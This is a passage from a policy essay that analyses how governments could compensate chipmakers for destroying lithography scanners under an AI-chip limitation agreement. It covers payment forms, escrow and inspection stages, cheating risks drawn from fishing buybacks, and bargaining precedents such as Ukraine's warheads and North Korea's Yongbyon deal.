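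A UN panel's investigation confirmed that the rules had major loopholes, according to Carbon Market Watch (2011), another campaign group. The mechanism's board suspended the rules in 2010. The revised rules cut the creditable waste rate from 3% to 1%, which reduced the income in the example from about $4,200 to $1,400 per tonne of coolant. From 2013 the European Union, the largest buyer, barred the credits from its carbon market. Since 2020 an amendment to the Montreal Protocol has required members to destroy the gas as far as practicable, which removes the case for paying much more than the destruction costs.

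The mistake was to base the payment on what the destruction was worth to buyers, regardless of what it cost the plants. A scanner scheme that issued tradable credits could repeat that mistake.

### Guaranteed output from inspected fabs

The owner of a fab that lost its scanners could receive the right to buy finished wafers from a fab that had kept its scanners under inspection. The owner would keep its customers and sell them the wafers under its own name.

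The price could be modelled on the uranium deal. Suppose the example fab could buy wafers for 35% less than their average market price over the past three years. If the market price held steady at €14,000 a wafer, the fab would pay €9,100 and earn €4,900 on each. If it could buy 5,000 wafers a month, a quarter of its old output, the right would be worth €294 million a year. Over the seven years its scanners would have lasted, at a discount rate of 10%, that comes to about €1.4 billion, most of the €1.7 billion a court might award.

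The inspected fab would bear the cost. It would still cover its running costs of €5,600 a wafer, but would earn €4,900 less per wafer than on the open market. That is defensible if the agreement made chips scarcer and raised the price of everything else the fab sold. Otherwise, governments would have to pay the difference.

The owner should have an option to buy, as the Western companies that took Russia's natural uranium did. If the market price fell suddenly to €9,000, the three-year average would still put the contract price above it, and the option would let the owner wait instead of having to buy every wafer at a loss.

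The inspected fab would have an incentive to deliver its worst wafers late, since it could sell good ones elsewhere for more, so the contract would need to specify quality and delivery times. The fab might also use the guarantee to argue for a higher limit on its own production, so the guaranteed wafers should count toward its existing limit. The arrangement would also be slow to start, because chip designs are specific to one manufacturer's process and moving a design to another fab can take a year or more.

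### Priority for new scanners

While ASML is sold out, a place near the front of the queue is valuable. An agreement could give that place to an owner that scrapped its old scanners and agreed to inspection of the new ones.

The example fab would lose about €3.5 billion in profit if it waited two years without any scanners. If priority in the queue cut the wait to one year, it would save €1.7 billion. Paying for seven new machines a year earlier would cost the owner roughly €0.1 billion in present value, so the place in the queue would be worth about €1.5 billion. Governments would pay nothing, but customers who moved down the queue would bear the cost, and some of them might be in countries that had scrapped no scanners.

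Replacing old scanners one for one with new, faster ones would raise the example fab's capacity by 44%, so an owner would be tempted to hand in old machines to upgrade. Governments should match the capacity of the old machines instead of their number, which for this fab would mean seven new scanners for ten old ones. The world would then have as much capacity as before, and the only gain would be that inspectors were watching it. To lengthen the time a country would need to rebuild, governments would have to give the owner fewer than seven.

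In China, priority would have to take the form of an export licence. Permission to buy a few restricted immersion scanners for an inspected fab could be worth more to a Chinese chipmaker than cash. Like the Russian uranium sales, such a licence would compensate the seller partly with access to a market. It would also weaken American and Dutch export controls, so Washington and The Hague might well refuse.

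### Tax credits

A government could let an owner deduct a fixed sum from its future tax bills for every scanner it scrapped. Legislators often find this easier than approving money each year, and the owner, unlike the recipients of Nunn–Lugar aid, does not depend on an annual budget.

Paying with credits would usually cost the government more than paying cash. Suppose the example fab's owner received €1.7 billion in credits, usable in equal parts over five years. At a discount rate of 10%, they would be worth only €1.3 billion to the owner today. To match €1.7 billion in cash, the government would have to give €2.2 billion of credits. If it could borrow at 3%, those credits would cost it about €2.1 billion in today's money, so it would do better to borrow €1.7 billion and pay the owner at once.

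The credit would also be useless to a company that stopped making a profit because it lost its scanners, unless the government let the company sell the credit or claim it in cash. A company with other profitable fabs could still use it.

Taxpayers in the host country would bear the whole cost unless other governments agreed to reimburse part of it. They might also pay twice. At a tax rate of 20%, the example fab could already save €160 million by deducting the machines' remaining €0.8 billion of book value as a loss. The United States also gives a 35% tax credit for investment in chip plants, so an American owner might pay only €130 million for a €200 million scanner after the credit. If the owner could then receive a payment based on the full price for scrapping it, it would profit from buying scanners to destroy them. The scheme should subtract earlier subsidies from its payments and exclude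 machines bought after the cut-off date.

### Quota credits for early destruction

If an agreement capped the production of advanced chips, it would need to give each fab a quota. Owners that scrapped scanners early could receive extra quota, to use at another inspected fab or to sell. The extra quota could shrink with each year an owner waited.

Suppose the example fab received extra quota for 60,000 wafers a year, a quarter of its old output, for seven years. If other fabs would pay €3,000 for the right to make one more wafer, the quota would bring in €180 million a year. Its present value would be almost €0.9 billion, or €88 million for each scanner. To reach €1.7 billion, the fab would need quota for about 116,000 wafers a year, nearly half its old output.

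If the total cap stayed the same, the other fabs would lose part of their quotas to make room for the credits. If governments raised the cap instead, those fabs would lose nothing, but the agreement would allow more chips than its members had intended. Governments would be tempted to raise it because they would not have to spend any money.

Credits could create the same incentive that undid the HFC-23 rules. A credit worth €88 million would not justify buying a new scanner for €240 million and scrapping it, but an owner with a worn-out early model worth only €30 million would gladly exchange it for the same credit. Governments would then record the loss of a scanner that was barely printing anything. They could avoid this by basing each credit on the number of wafers the scanner had printed before the talks became public. Using a later period would encourage owners to run their machines harder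 to raise the count.

Even a credit based on past output could become too generous, because nobody can know the price of quota in advance. In the example, if the price rose from €3,000 to €9,000 a wafer, the credit would be worth €263 million per scanner, more than the price of a new one. Governments could prevent this by offering to sell extra quota at a fixed price, but that would again raise the cap. It would be safer to limit the total value of credits an owner could receive for each machine, and to cancel any quota left once the owner reached that limit.

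## Tying payment to proof of destruction

The fund needs proof that the machines have been destroyed before it hands over most of the payment, whether the owner receives cash, credits or a place in ASML's queue. A contract can release the money in stages, as the Multilateral Fund did with its yearly tranches to China, and make each stage depend on evidence that an outsider can check.

Fishing offers the best evidence on how such payments go wrong, because governments have paid owners to scrap working boats for decades. Between 1994 and 2013 the European Union set aside €1.6 billion for this, according to the trade magazine World Fishing. Fishing boats are like scanners in that private firms earn money with them and can use the payment to buy replacements.

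### The contract, step by step

Suppose the fund agrees to pay the example fab the €1.7 billion that a court might award, or €170 million for each scanner.

The owner first registers every scanner it has, including any it doesn't plan to scrap. The register lists each machine's serial number, model, location, upgrades and condition, the serial numbers of its mirrors and light source, and the number of wafers it has printed. The fund can check the list against ASML's delivery records. For AI chips, Scher and colleagues would give governments 120 days to submit a register and require an update at least every 90 days. Registering scanners should take less time, since there are only about 350 EUV machines. The contract also sets the cut-off date for new orders. For a machine ordered before then but not yet delivered, the fund pays only the cost of cancelling the order.

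The next step is to value the scanners while they are still running, so that an appraiser can see what they do. The agreed price should bind the owner, who could otherwise withdraw whenever chip prices rose. The US *Fishing Capacity Reduction Framework*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, treats an owner's bid in a fishing buyback as an irrevocable offer.

The fund then pays the whole €1.7 billion into escrow, an account at a neutral bank that releases money only when it receives specified documents. This protects the owner from a legislature that changes its mind, as Congress did over Shchuch'ye. Under the European Union's *Measures Financed Under Shared Management* (2014), boat owners received their money only after the vessel had left the fleet register and its licences had been withdrawn for good, which protected only the payer. The owner of a trawler worth €1 million might accept that,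 but a chipmaker would be foolish to scrap a €170 million machine on a promise of later payment. If a bank has lent money against the scanners, the escrow account should pay that lender first, in return for a written release of its claim.

The rest of the money could go out as follows.

| Stage | Evidence | Per scanner | Ten scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Inspectors watch the scanner print a test batch, then seal it | €40 million | €400 million |
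| Destruction | Inspectors watch the mirrors and light source being destroyed and sign a certificate | €70 million | €700 million |
| Final audit, two years later | No missing parts and no replacement capacity | €60 million | €600 million |

The payment at shutdown should be fairly small, because a sealed scanner can be restarted. It can't be zero, because the fab's income stops that day while its wages and loan payments continue. Inspectors should keep the gap between shutdown and destruction short, because the example fab loses about €167 million in profit each month its machines stand idle.

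If the agreement collapses before the machines are destroyed, the owner should get them back, keep enough of the shutdown payment to cover the idle months, and return the rest to the governments. If it collapses afterwards, the owner has done its part and should receive the holdback at once. An owner that was paid the market value of its machines has nothing to refund, since it must buy new ones to start again. But an owner that received €7.7 billion for seven years of lost profit, and could resume production after three, would have been paid for four years of profit that it didn't lose. One possible formula comes from European Union rules from 2021, under which fishers who take money to stop fishing for five years, and return early, must repay an amount in proportion to the time remaining. On that basis the owner would repay four-sevenths, or €4.4 billion.

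The same formula would be far too lenient for a firm that secretly rebuilt while the agreement was in force. A firm that did so in the last of the seven years would repay only a seventh of the money. It should repay everything, as American phone carriers must if they break the rules on replacing Huawei equipment. The obligation also needs to cover its parent company and affiliates, or a sister firm could install the new scanners. The EU bars an owner paid to give up a boat from registering another for five years, but a ban on new scanners would have to last as long as the agreement.

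### Machines bought because a payment is expected

Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2005) argue in *Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries* that boat buybacks can do harm. If boat owners expect a buyback, they take the future payment into account when deciding whether to invest, which generally worsens both the industry's finances and the fish stocks. Many economists had thought buybacks were at worst ineffective, because new capacity tends to creep back in.

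The same thing could happen with scanners even if the fund paid less than the price of a new one. Suppose a chipmaker is considering a €240 million scanner. The profits from the scanner are worth €300 million today if the chip market stays strong and €100 million if it slumps, and the two are equally likely. The average is €200 million, so the firm doesn't buy. If the firm expects the fund to offer €200 million for the machine in a slump, the average rises to €250 million and it buys. Any expected offer above €180 million would have this effect. The fund would then pay to remove a scanner that would not have existed without the fund, much as some coolant plants made extra HFC-23 to be paid for burning it.

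If firms bought or kept scanners to collect the payment, the signs would probably be new machines that print very little and old ones that a fab would normally have retired. A cut-off date removes the incentive only if it falls before firms start to expect a payment. Governments would therefore have to backdate the rule to before the first public report of the talks. A fab that ordered a scanner in good faith a week after that date would get nothing for it, and would have a decent argument in court. Paying such owners a reduced price, well under the €180 million in the example, would be fairer and would still give firms no reason to buy scanners for the payment.

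One cut-off date doesn't settle what happens in the next round. *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative*, a follow-up by Clark, Munro and colleagues, explains why a government's promise of no more buybacks is hard to believe. The government does best to make that promise, so that nobody invests in the hope of another buyback. But once owners have built too many boats anyway, it does best to pay again, and the owners know this. Replacing limits on the number of boats with individual transferable quotas, which are tradable rights to a share of the catch, may not remove the problem entirely. The prospect of government money can also displace private money. Norwegian boat owners abandoned a plan to finance their own buyback when they learned that the government was prepared to pay.

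Governments can restrict the supply of EUV scanners more easily than the supply of boats, because only ASML makes the scanners, while almost any shipyard can build a trawler. A government that doubted its own promise not to pay could ask the Dutch government to stop issuing export permits for scanners.

### Old and broken machines

If the price is the same for any machine, an owner will sell its worst one. *Fisheries Buybacks*, a collection of research on schemes that buy back fishing vessels, reports that a low offer attracts only the less productive vessels, and suggests taking bids or raising the price over several rounds. Owners also offered boats that no longer fished.

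The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, examined thirty projects to scrap fishing boats, ten each in France, Spain and the United Kingdom. Five of the boats were inactive when their owners applied, according to *Have EU measures contributed to adapting the capacity of the fishing fleets* (2011). One Spanish boat had burned off South America in September 2007. Its owner applied the following June, proved that the boat had fished for more than 120 days in the previous year, and received €1.6 million. A French owner received €1.3 million for a boat whose navigation licence had expired two years earlier. In England, an owner had already transferred one boat's licence to another of their vessels. On the authorities' advice, the owner licensed the boat again for nine days and then surrendered the licence for payment.

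Thirty projects are too few to give a reliable rate, but the Spanish fire shows that an owner can meet a rule about past activity with a vessel that is already wrecked. The 2021 EU rules are stricter, requiring a vessel to be registered as active and to have fished for at least 90 days in each of the two previous years, but they still test only past activity. A scanner should also have to print a batch of wafers in front of inspectors on the day of the shutdown, at close to its registered speed. The wafer count in the register should end at the cut-off date, for the same reason as with quota credits.

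A broken scanner still has to be destroyed, because its mirrors might be undamaged. Under the sensible rule that Scher and colleagues set out for AI chips, a broken or surplus chip counts as working until the technical body has certified its destruction. The same rule would suit scanners, provided the fund kept the duty to destroy separate from the price. The fund could then demand the destruction of a burned-out machine and pay only what its parts were worth.

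Most countries in the audit based payments on a boat's tonnage alone, with little regard to what it caught. Four of the ten French boats had landed almost none of the cod that the schemes were supposed to protect, and in one case cod was 0.1% of the catch. This mistake matters less for scanners, because any of them can switch from making phone chips to making AI chips.

### One machine, two payments

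During the fuel price crisis of 2008, the EU offered extra money to groups of owners that cut their fleets. France claimed that two such groups had removed 1,480 tons of capacity, a third of their total. The auditors found that ten of the eighteen scrapped vessels, amounting to 1,213 tons, had already been accepted for scrapping under earlier schemes. So the 2008 offer had removed only 267 additional tons, 6% of the groups' capacity.

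Poor registers made this kind of error easy to miss. France had scrapped 155 vessels with money from the EU's fisheries fund for 2007–2013, and its register showed 87 of them as having received no public aid. Britain's register contained the same mistake for 62 vessels and listed another three as still active.

A scanner's owner could claim twice for the same machine, either from a national scheme and the international fund or through a tax credit and a buyout. The easiest safeguard is a single register for all countries that allows only one payment per serial number. The owner should also declare any subsidy or insurance payment it has received for the machine. Because engineers can swap a scanner's modules, inspectors need to record the main parts as well as the frame. Otherwise a firm could move the same old mirrors from one frame to another and have them recorded as destroyed twice.

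### Kept parts and the size of the holdback

The mirrors and light source are the parts most worth hiding. Before the inspectors arrive, an owner could swap them for worn-out ones and sell the good ones to a buyer who cannot lawfully get a scanner. Signs of this would include parts whose serial numbers don't match the register, and a fab that stops ordering spares from ASML while its other machines stay as busy as before. Checking numbers against a list isn't enough, as Nunn–Lugar auditors found when they could not open rocket-fuel containers, so inspectors also need to measure the mirrors.

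The holdback is there to make hiding parts unprofitable. Let K be the value of the kept parts to the owner, R the holdback, F the fine for cheating and q the probability that inspectors find out. Assume for now that the parts themselves are never recovered. An honest owner receives R. A cheat can expect:

K + (1 − q) × R − q × F

Cheating doesn't pay when this is no more than R, which simplifies to:

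q × (R + F) ≥ K

Suppose a buyer shut out of the market would pay €60 million for the parts of one scanner. That is two and a half times what they might be worth to ASML as spares, on the earlier assumption of a tenth of the price of a new machine. If inspectors have an even chance of catching the owner, the holdback and the fine must add up to at least €120 million. Without a fine, the fund would have to withhold 71% of the €170 million price. With a €60 million fine, it would need to withhold only €60 million, the figure in the payment table.

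| Value of kept parts | q = 0.25 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €24 million | €96 million | €48 million | €30 million |
| €60 million | €240 million | €120 million | €75 million |
| €120 million | €480 million | €240 million | €150 million |

The table gives the smallest combined holdback and fine that deters cheating on one scanner. If the parts are worth €60 million and inspectors catch only one cheat in four, that total exceeds the price of the machine, so withholding the entire payment would not deter cheating without a large fine.

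Better inspection is usually cheaper than a bigger holdback. An owner that could earn 10% elsewhere would value €120 million paid in two years at only €99 million today. It would add the €21 million difference to its asking price. For ten scanners, that comes to more than €200 million, enough to pay for many inspectors. The delay also weakens the deterrent, because an owner that cheats has its €60 million now and risks losing money it would have received later. Paying interest on the escrow account would partly solve both problems.

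A fine deters only if the fund can collect it, and a chipmaker's own government may not help. The owner could instead provide a bank guarantee for €60 million per scanner when it signs. A firm caught with parts from one scanner could also lose the holdback on all ten. If inspectors had a separate 50% chance of discovering each theft, they would almost certainly catch an owner that cheated on all ten, and a holdback of about €60 million per scanner would be enough without a fine. But the owner could hide all the parts in one place, and its chance of getting away with it would then still be 50%, so keeping the guarantee would be safer.

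Inspectors also make mistakes. If they wrongly accuse an honest owner with probability e, the condition becomes:

(q − e) × (R + F) ≥ K

With q at 0.5 and e at 0.1, the holdback and fine must total at least €150 million, and an honest owner would expect to lose €15 million through no fault of its own. Owners will reasonably want the right to appeal to an independent arbitrator before they lose any money.

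The formula applies to firms that want a profit. A government planning a secret fab might value a set of mirrors at far more than €60 million, and could quietly repay the firm whatever it lost. No holdback would stop that, so inspectors would have to see the mirrors destroyed in the fab before anything left the building.

### Whether total capacity has fallen

Even if every scanner in the contract is genuine, complete and properly destroyed, the fab could still end up printing as many wafers as before. Denmark's fuel-crisis scheme, for example, required owners to spend at least as much as they received for scrapped boats on modernising, building or importing others. They scrapped 34 of 40 vessels and acquired ten, six of them newly built. The tonnage of actual boats rose 16%, from 5,742 to 6,639. Danish officials reported a 43% cut, from 11,555 tons to 6,639, because half of their starting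 figure consisted of unused rights to buy vessels.

A net-capacity test would have caught this. The fund pays in proportion to the fall in the owner's total capacity:

share of price due = (capacity before − capacity after) / capacity scrapped

The share can't be more than one or less than zero. Suppose the example fab scraps three of its ten scanners, each of which prints 160 wafers an hour, and is due €510 million. Before the final audit it installs two new ones that print 230 an hour. The fab has scrapped 480 wafers an hour of capacity, but its total capacity has fallen by only 20, from 1,600 to 1,580. The share is 20/480, or about 4%, so the fab has earned only €21 million. It has already received €330 million in the first two payments and must return €309 million.

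Upgrades count as well. If the fab bought no more scanners but raised its seven remaining ones from 160 to 200 wafers an hour, its capacity would fall by 200 wafers an hour and it would keep 42% of the price. In fishing this is called capital stuffing, and the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Fishing* warns that it can cancel the benefit of a buyback. The EU measured boats by tonnage and engine power, which missed much of the added capacity. The auditors found one British skipper who had received EU money for a new propulsion system and reported that his boat was faster and caught more fish. Scanner capacity should therefore be measured on the machine, as wafers printed per hour in a standard test.

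The test must also specify whose capacity counts. If the fund checked only the firm that sold its scanners, a neighbouring fab could order replacements. If it checked the whole country, an honest firm could lose its holdback because of a rival's purchase. The EU tried to solve this by lowering each country's capacity ceiling by the amount scrapped with public money. The rule was sound, but the ceilings were already so high that lowering them had little effect. A scanner agreement could apply the test to each firm's own capacity and set each country's ceiling at the capacity inspectors measured when the register opened, so that lowering it after any scrapping would immediately limit replacement.

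The boat schemes may still have achieved something despite these failures. A reply to the auditors published by the trade site FiskerForum argued that scrapping had contributed substantially to reducing fishing deaths among fish stocks, above all North Sea cod and plaice. The industry has an interest in that conclusion, but the audit doesn't contradict it, since it focused more on how governments spent the money and counted the boats than on what happened to the fish.

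### Who signs the certificate

National governments kept the EU's fleet registers, and did it badly even after the 2011 report. *EU fisheries controls*, a summary of a later audit, reports that none of the four countries visited had checked the tonnage of its vessels, and two had not checked engine power. A host government whose firms stand to receive billions has even less reason to look closely. ASML's engineers could identify a substituted mirror better than anyone, but the company has an interest in recovering the good mirrors.

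The draft by Scher and colleagues requires its international technical body to oversee any destruction of AI chips, and it bars anyone from salvaging or reselling their components without the body's express permission. The draft doesn't tie any payment to the destruction certificate, and its article on chipmaking equipment has no equivalent provisions.

A certificate that released €70 million would need more detail than one that only removed a chip from a list. It would have to identify the scanner and its main parts by serial number, record the result of the test batch, and state who watched the destruction. ASML could certify the identity of the parts, and inspectors from the technical body could certify their destruction. The escrow bank would then pay on the basis of the certificate, without needing to assess the scanner itself.

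The draft also lets either the United States or China veto the technical body's decisions. A veto would delay some paperwork in the case of chips, but with scanners it could let Washington hold up payment to a Chinese fab that had already destroyed its machines, or let Beijing do the same to an American one. The contract should therefore give each government a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to object to a certificate and give its reasons. An arbitrator would decide any objection, and if neither government objected in time, the bank would pay.

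## Judging whether the offer would persuade firms and states

An escrow account and a careful certificate help only after an owner has agreed to sell and its government has agreed to allow the sale. A firm compares the payment with the profit it would give up. A government also considers its armed forces, its chip supply and its standing in the world, and a market price covers none of these.

### What a firm would accept

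In the auction example, the fab's owner wanted at least €7.7 billion, which is seven years of lost profit minus what its other tools would sell for. That figure leaves out lost customers and the advantage rivals would gain.

Suppose the agreement ended after seven years and the fab reopened with new scanners, but ran half empty for two years while it won back the chip designers that had gone elsewhere. It would lose €1.0 billion in each of those two years, a total of about €0.9 billion in today's money. Suppose also that chip prices rose by 10% because other fabs had scrapped their machines. A fab that had kept its scanners would then earn an extra €336 million a year, or about €1.6 billion over seven years in today's money, which an owner that sold would forgo.

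| What the owner gives up by selling | Value today |
|---|---|
| Seven years of profit | €9.7 billion |
| Customers that are slow to return | €0.9 billion |
| Higher prices while other fabs are closed | €1.6 billion |
| Less the sale of its other tools | −€2.0 billion |
| Lowest payment it would accept | €10.2 billion |

This is six times the €1.7 billion a court might award, but the owner can insist on it only if its government will not order the destruction. If limits on AI chips had already halved the fab's profit, the owner would want only about €3 billion after selling its tools.

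If owners can refuse and the programme needs every machine, the last owner to sign can hold out for far more than its loss. The owners of the five fabs in the auction would together accept €27.2 billion for their fifty scanners. Suppose governments would pay up to €60 billion, which leaves a surplus of €32.8 billion to share. If each owner expects to sign last and asks for half of that surplus on top of its minimum, the five demands add up to €109 billion, and the deal fails even though everyone could have gained from it.

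Company law in most EU countries deals with holdouts by letting a bidder that has bought 90% or 95% of a company's shares force the remaining shareholders to sell at a fair price. Governments could likewise agree that once the owners of 80% of the scanners have accepted, the rest must sell on the same terms. This would stop a small owner from holding out, but not TSMC, because the others could not reach 80% without it. Only Taiwan's government could compel TSMC, so the price a firm will accept depends mostly on what its government has decided.

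### What a state adds to the calculation

A government gains by joining when

payment + gain from other countries' cuts + cost of refusing > its firms' losses + strategic loss

A state's gain from other countries' cuts is the value it puts on rivals making fewer AI chips. The penalty for refusing might be sanctions or isolation. The strategic loss includes chips for weapons, protection against an embargo, and the prestige of an advanced industry. Nobody can look up these values, but past bargains show roughly what states have accepted in return for giving up something they prized.

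### Ukraine's warheads

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, although Moscow kept the launch codes. In November 1993 Ukraine's parliament agreed to give up only 42% of them. Two months later the Ukrainian, Russian and American presidents signed a statement under which Ukraine would send all the warheads to Russia. In return it would get security assurances, payment for the uranium, and Nunn–Lugar aid for scrapping missiles, silos and bombers.

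Russia first gave Ukraine reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium in exchange for at least 200 warheads within ten months. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to start this exchange, according to the annex to the *Trilateral Statement* (1994). At the prices in the Russian–American uranium deal, the uranium in the fuel was worth about $79 million, so the advance covered about three-quarters of it. According to Middle East Transparent, Russia also agreed in February 1994 to write off Ukrainian debt in return for smaller warheads that it had already removed.

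The money was modest, totaling roughly $1.5 billion, or about 3% of Ukraine's yearly output at the time. At the same uranium prices, all the strategic warheads were worth about $1.1 billion. Nunn–Lugar aid added $177 million already committed and $175 million more that Washington intended to give, according to *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994). The fuel mattered more than its dollar value, because reactors made about a third of Ukraine's electricity and ran on Russian fuel.

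Political terms probably counted for more than the payments. Ukraine's parliament voted to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1994 on condition that the country receive a signed document giving it security guarantees. Brookings' *The Trilateral Process* suggests that the January deal's removal of a major obstacle to normal relations with the West may have been as important as the payments. Ukraine was also giving up weapons that it could not readily use and could hardly afford to maintain, so its strategic loss was smaller than the number of warheads implies.

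The leader of Ukraine's parliamentary opposition objected from the start, saying that the president had "shamefully surrendered to American and Russian pressure", according to Deseret News' *3-Way Pact Sets Stage for Ukraine Disarmament*. Twenty years later the American diplomat Steven Pifer, who had worked on the talks, called the bargain a "win-win-win" in Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes*. Russia seized Crimea within weeks of the twentieth anniversary and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

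Opinion has since turned against the bargain. Bill Clinton said in 2023 that he regretted his part in persuading Ukraine to disarm, and in 2024 Ukraine's foreign ministry called the assurances a monument to short-sightedness. Pifer is still right that Ukraine avoided the isolation that North Korea and Iran face, and nobody knows whether Ukraine could have turned the warheads into a working deterrent. Ukraine did receive the fuel and the aid, but Russia broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders, and the assurances did not oblige the United States to defend Ukraine. A government asked to scrap scanners in return for similar assurances would now give them little weight.

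### Two payments to North Korea

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and stopped building two larger reactors. The United States promised to arrange two modern power reactors by a target date of 2003 and 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first was ready. North Korea would finish dismantling the old plants only when the new reactors were complete.

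Each side therefore left the hardest step until the end. Congress disliked the deal, and oil shipments often ran late. The builders did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. Two months later Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and restarted Yongbyon. The United States had spent about $400 million, mostly on oil, and South Korea and Japan had paid most of the roughly $1.5 billion spent on the unfinished reactors.

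This money bought an eight-year halt in plutonium production at Yongbyon, and the two larger reactors, which could have made far more, never ran. But North Korea still had the plants when the deal collapsed, so it could start making plutonium again within months.

In June 2008, during a later round of talks, North Korea blew up the cooling tower at Yongbyon in front of television cameras. The United States paid about $2.5 million for the demolition. The talks broke down within a year, and in 2013 North Korea restarted the reactor, cooling it with river water instead of rebuilding the tower. The tower was the most visible part of the plant and one of the easiest to do without. Paying to destroy a scanner's frame while leaving its mirrors intact would be similar.

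### How China would probably respond

China would be hard to persuade with money. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres estimate in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent and that as few as 20% of the chips work. Since China pays so much extra to make its own chips, it won't sell its scanners at market value.

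Access to foreign chips would not tempt Beijing much either, because China is trying to stop relying on American chips, whereas Ukraine needed Russian fuel. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it is allowed to buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He attributed this to China's wish to build its own industry.

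China would also find the scanners very hard to replace. It began making its own immersion scanners in 2026, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports a target of five a year, compared with the 130 that ASML makes. At five a year, replacing China's 250 to 450 machines would take 50 to 90 years.

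China's EUV machine is further off. A prototype reportedly exists, but it won't be commercially viable before 2030, according to *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) from CNAS, a Washington think tank. In October 2026 a Chinese start-up showed an EUV light source with an output of 15 watts. Early ASML production machines had 125 to 150 watts, which was still too little for mass production, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The start-up also seems to have measured its output at a point that gives a higher reading.

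As Chinese toolmakers improve, China will lose less by scrapping foreign machines, but scrapping them will also achieve less unless the agreement covers Chinese toolmakers.

Fedasiuk and Torres put China's chip output at 1–2% of the capacity of the American-led industry. If both sides cut capacity by 30%, a ratio of 2 to 100 becomes 1.4 to 70, and China is as far behind as before in relative terms. Beijing would therefore probably ask for equal ceilings or for scrapping only EUV scanners, and in either case for an end to export controls. Washington would resist all three demands.

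### Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States

Many Taiwanese believe that the world's dependence on TSMC makes a Chinese attack less likely and foreign help more likely. Whether or not they are right, a government that shares this belief will not sell the fabs for cash. It would want a security promise, and Ukraine's experience has made such promises less believable. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Trump repeated at the Shenzhen summit in November 2026 that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". That is an old American position, but Taipei would notice that he repeated it at a meeting with Xi.

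South Korea is in a better position to accept money. It has a defence treaty with the United States and hosts American troops, so its security depends less on its fabs. But chips make up about a quarter of its exports, and its main worry would be losing the memory market to Chinese firms. It would probably insist that those firms cut back as well.

The Netherlands has little chipmaking of its own, so it would mainly lose ASML's sales. Because every scanner depends on ASML's parts and service, the Dutch government could make the agreement much easier or much harder to enforce. Other governments could probably win its consent by paying ASML for dismantling scanners and for lost service work.

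The United States has fewer scanners than Taiwan or South Korea, but American companies buy most of the AI chips made in those two countries. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that holds this view would see a cut in chip supply as a strategic loss, however much money its fabs received.

### What Washington and Beijing have discussed so far

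*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the US and Chinese governments announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in September 2026, and that the White House said it would meet by November. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent listed its aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping humans in control, and warning each other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). After the summit, he said the two presidents had agreed that humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI.

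Neither government has reported any talks on limiting chip production, let alone on destroying scanners. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, former American official Chris McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese users abroad, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also used the meeting to oppose global rules on AI. Talks on scrapping scanners would require both governments to change their positions far more than a larger budget could persuade them to.

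### Paying in full or paying little

The case for paying owners in full is that their cooperation makes the agreement cheaper to carry out. Owners that expect a fair price register their machines, let inspectors in and lend their engineers, while those that expect to lose money hide parts, go to court and lobby their governments to leave the agreement. The €80 billion needed to replace every EUV scanner is affordable if governments believe that the alternative is a catastrophe. But if every owner were free to refuse, the bill could exceed the €340 billion estimated for lost profits. Even full payment to the firms would not cover the strategic loss to states.

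The argument for paying little is that payment rewards whoever built up the most. North Korea accepted aid for freezing Yongbyon in 1994, for disabling it in 2007 and for demolishing the tower in 2008, and then ran the reactor again. In 2009 the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, said he was "tired of buying the same horse twice". Destroying the scanners' mirrors and barring new orders would largely prevent governments having to pay twice for the same concession.

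The argument fits China's stockpile less well than it seems to. Fedasiuk and Torres attribute much of the buying to a two-year gap before the Netherlands widened its export controls in 2024, so Chinese firms were stocking up ahead of a ban, not in the hope of being paid to destroy the machines. A cut-off date deals with machines bought to collect the payment, and underpaying owners who bought for ordinary reasons would only make them resist.

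### Cutting off supplies

Immersion scanners need specialist maintenance about every six months, and ASML often provides it on site in China. CNAS argues that ending this service would seriously degrade the Chinese fleet within a year. Governments could start doing this without China's consent and at almost no direct cost to themselves.

A servicing ban would also make a buyout cheaper. Suppose the example fab lost its service contract, earned its normal profit for one year and half that the next, and then closed. If it refused to sell, it would earn about €2.6 billion in profit, plus €1.7 billion from selling its tools two years late. Since it could sell the tools for €2.0 billion now, it would accept €2.3 billion for its scanners, instead of €7.7 billion without the ban.

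The saving comes at the expense of the owner, its customers and ASML. CNAS concedes that allied toolmakers would suffer while American chipmakers benefited. China could also retaliate by restricting exports of minerals that chipmakers need, such as gallium and germanium.

Opponents of supply cuts say the cuts drive China to build its own machines. ASML's finance chief made this argument about the MATCH Act, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*, though his company would lose sales under the bill. CNAS fairly replies that China has been trying for more than a decade and will not stop either way. The stronger objection is that a scanner left without service still exists. If China learned to service it, or the ban lapsed, it could work again, and nobody would have inspected it in the meantime.

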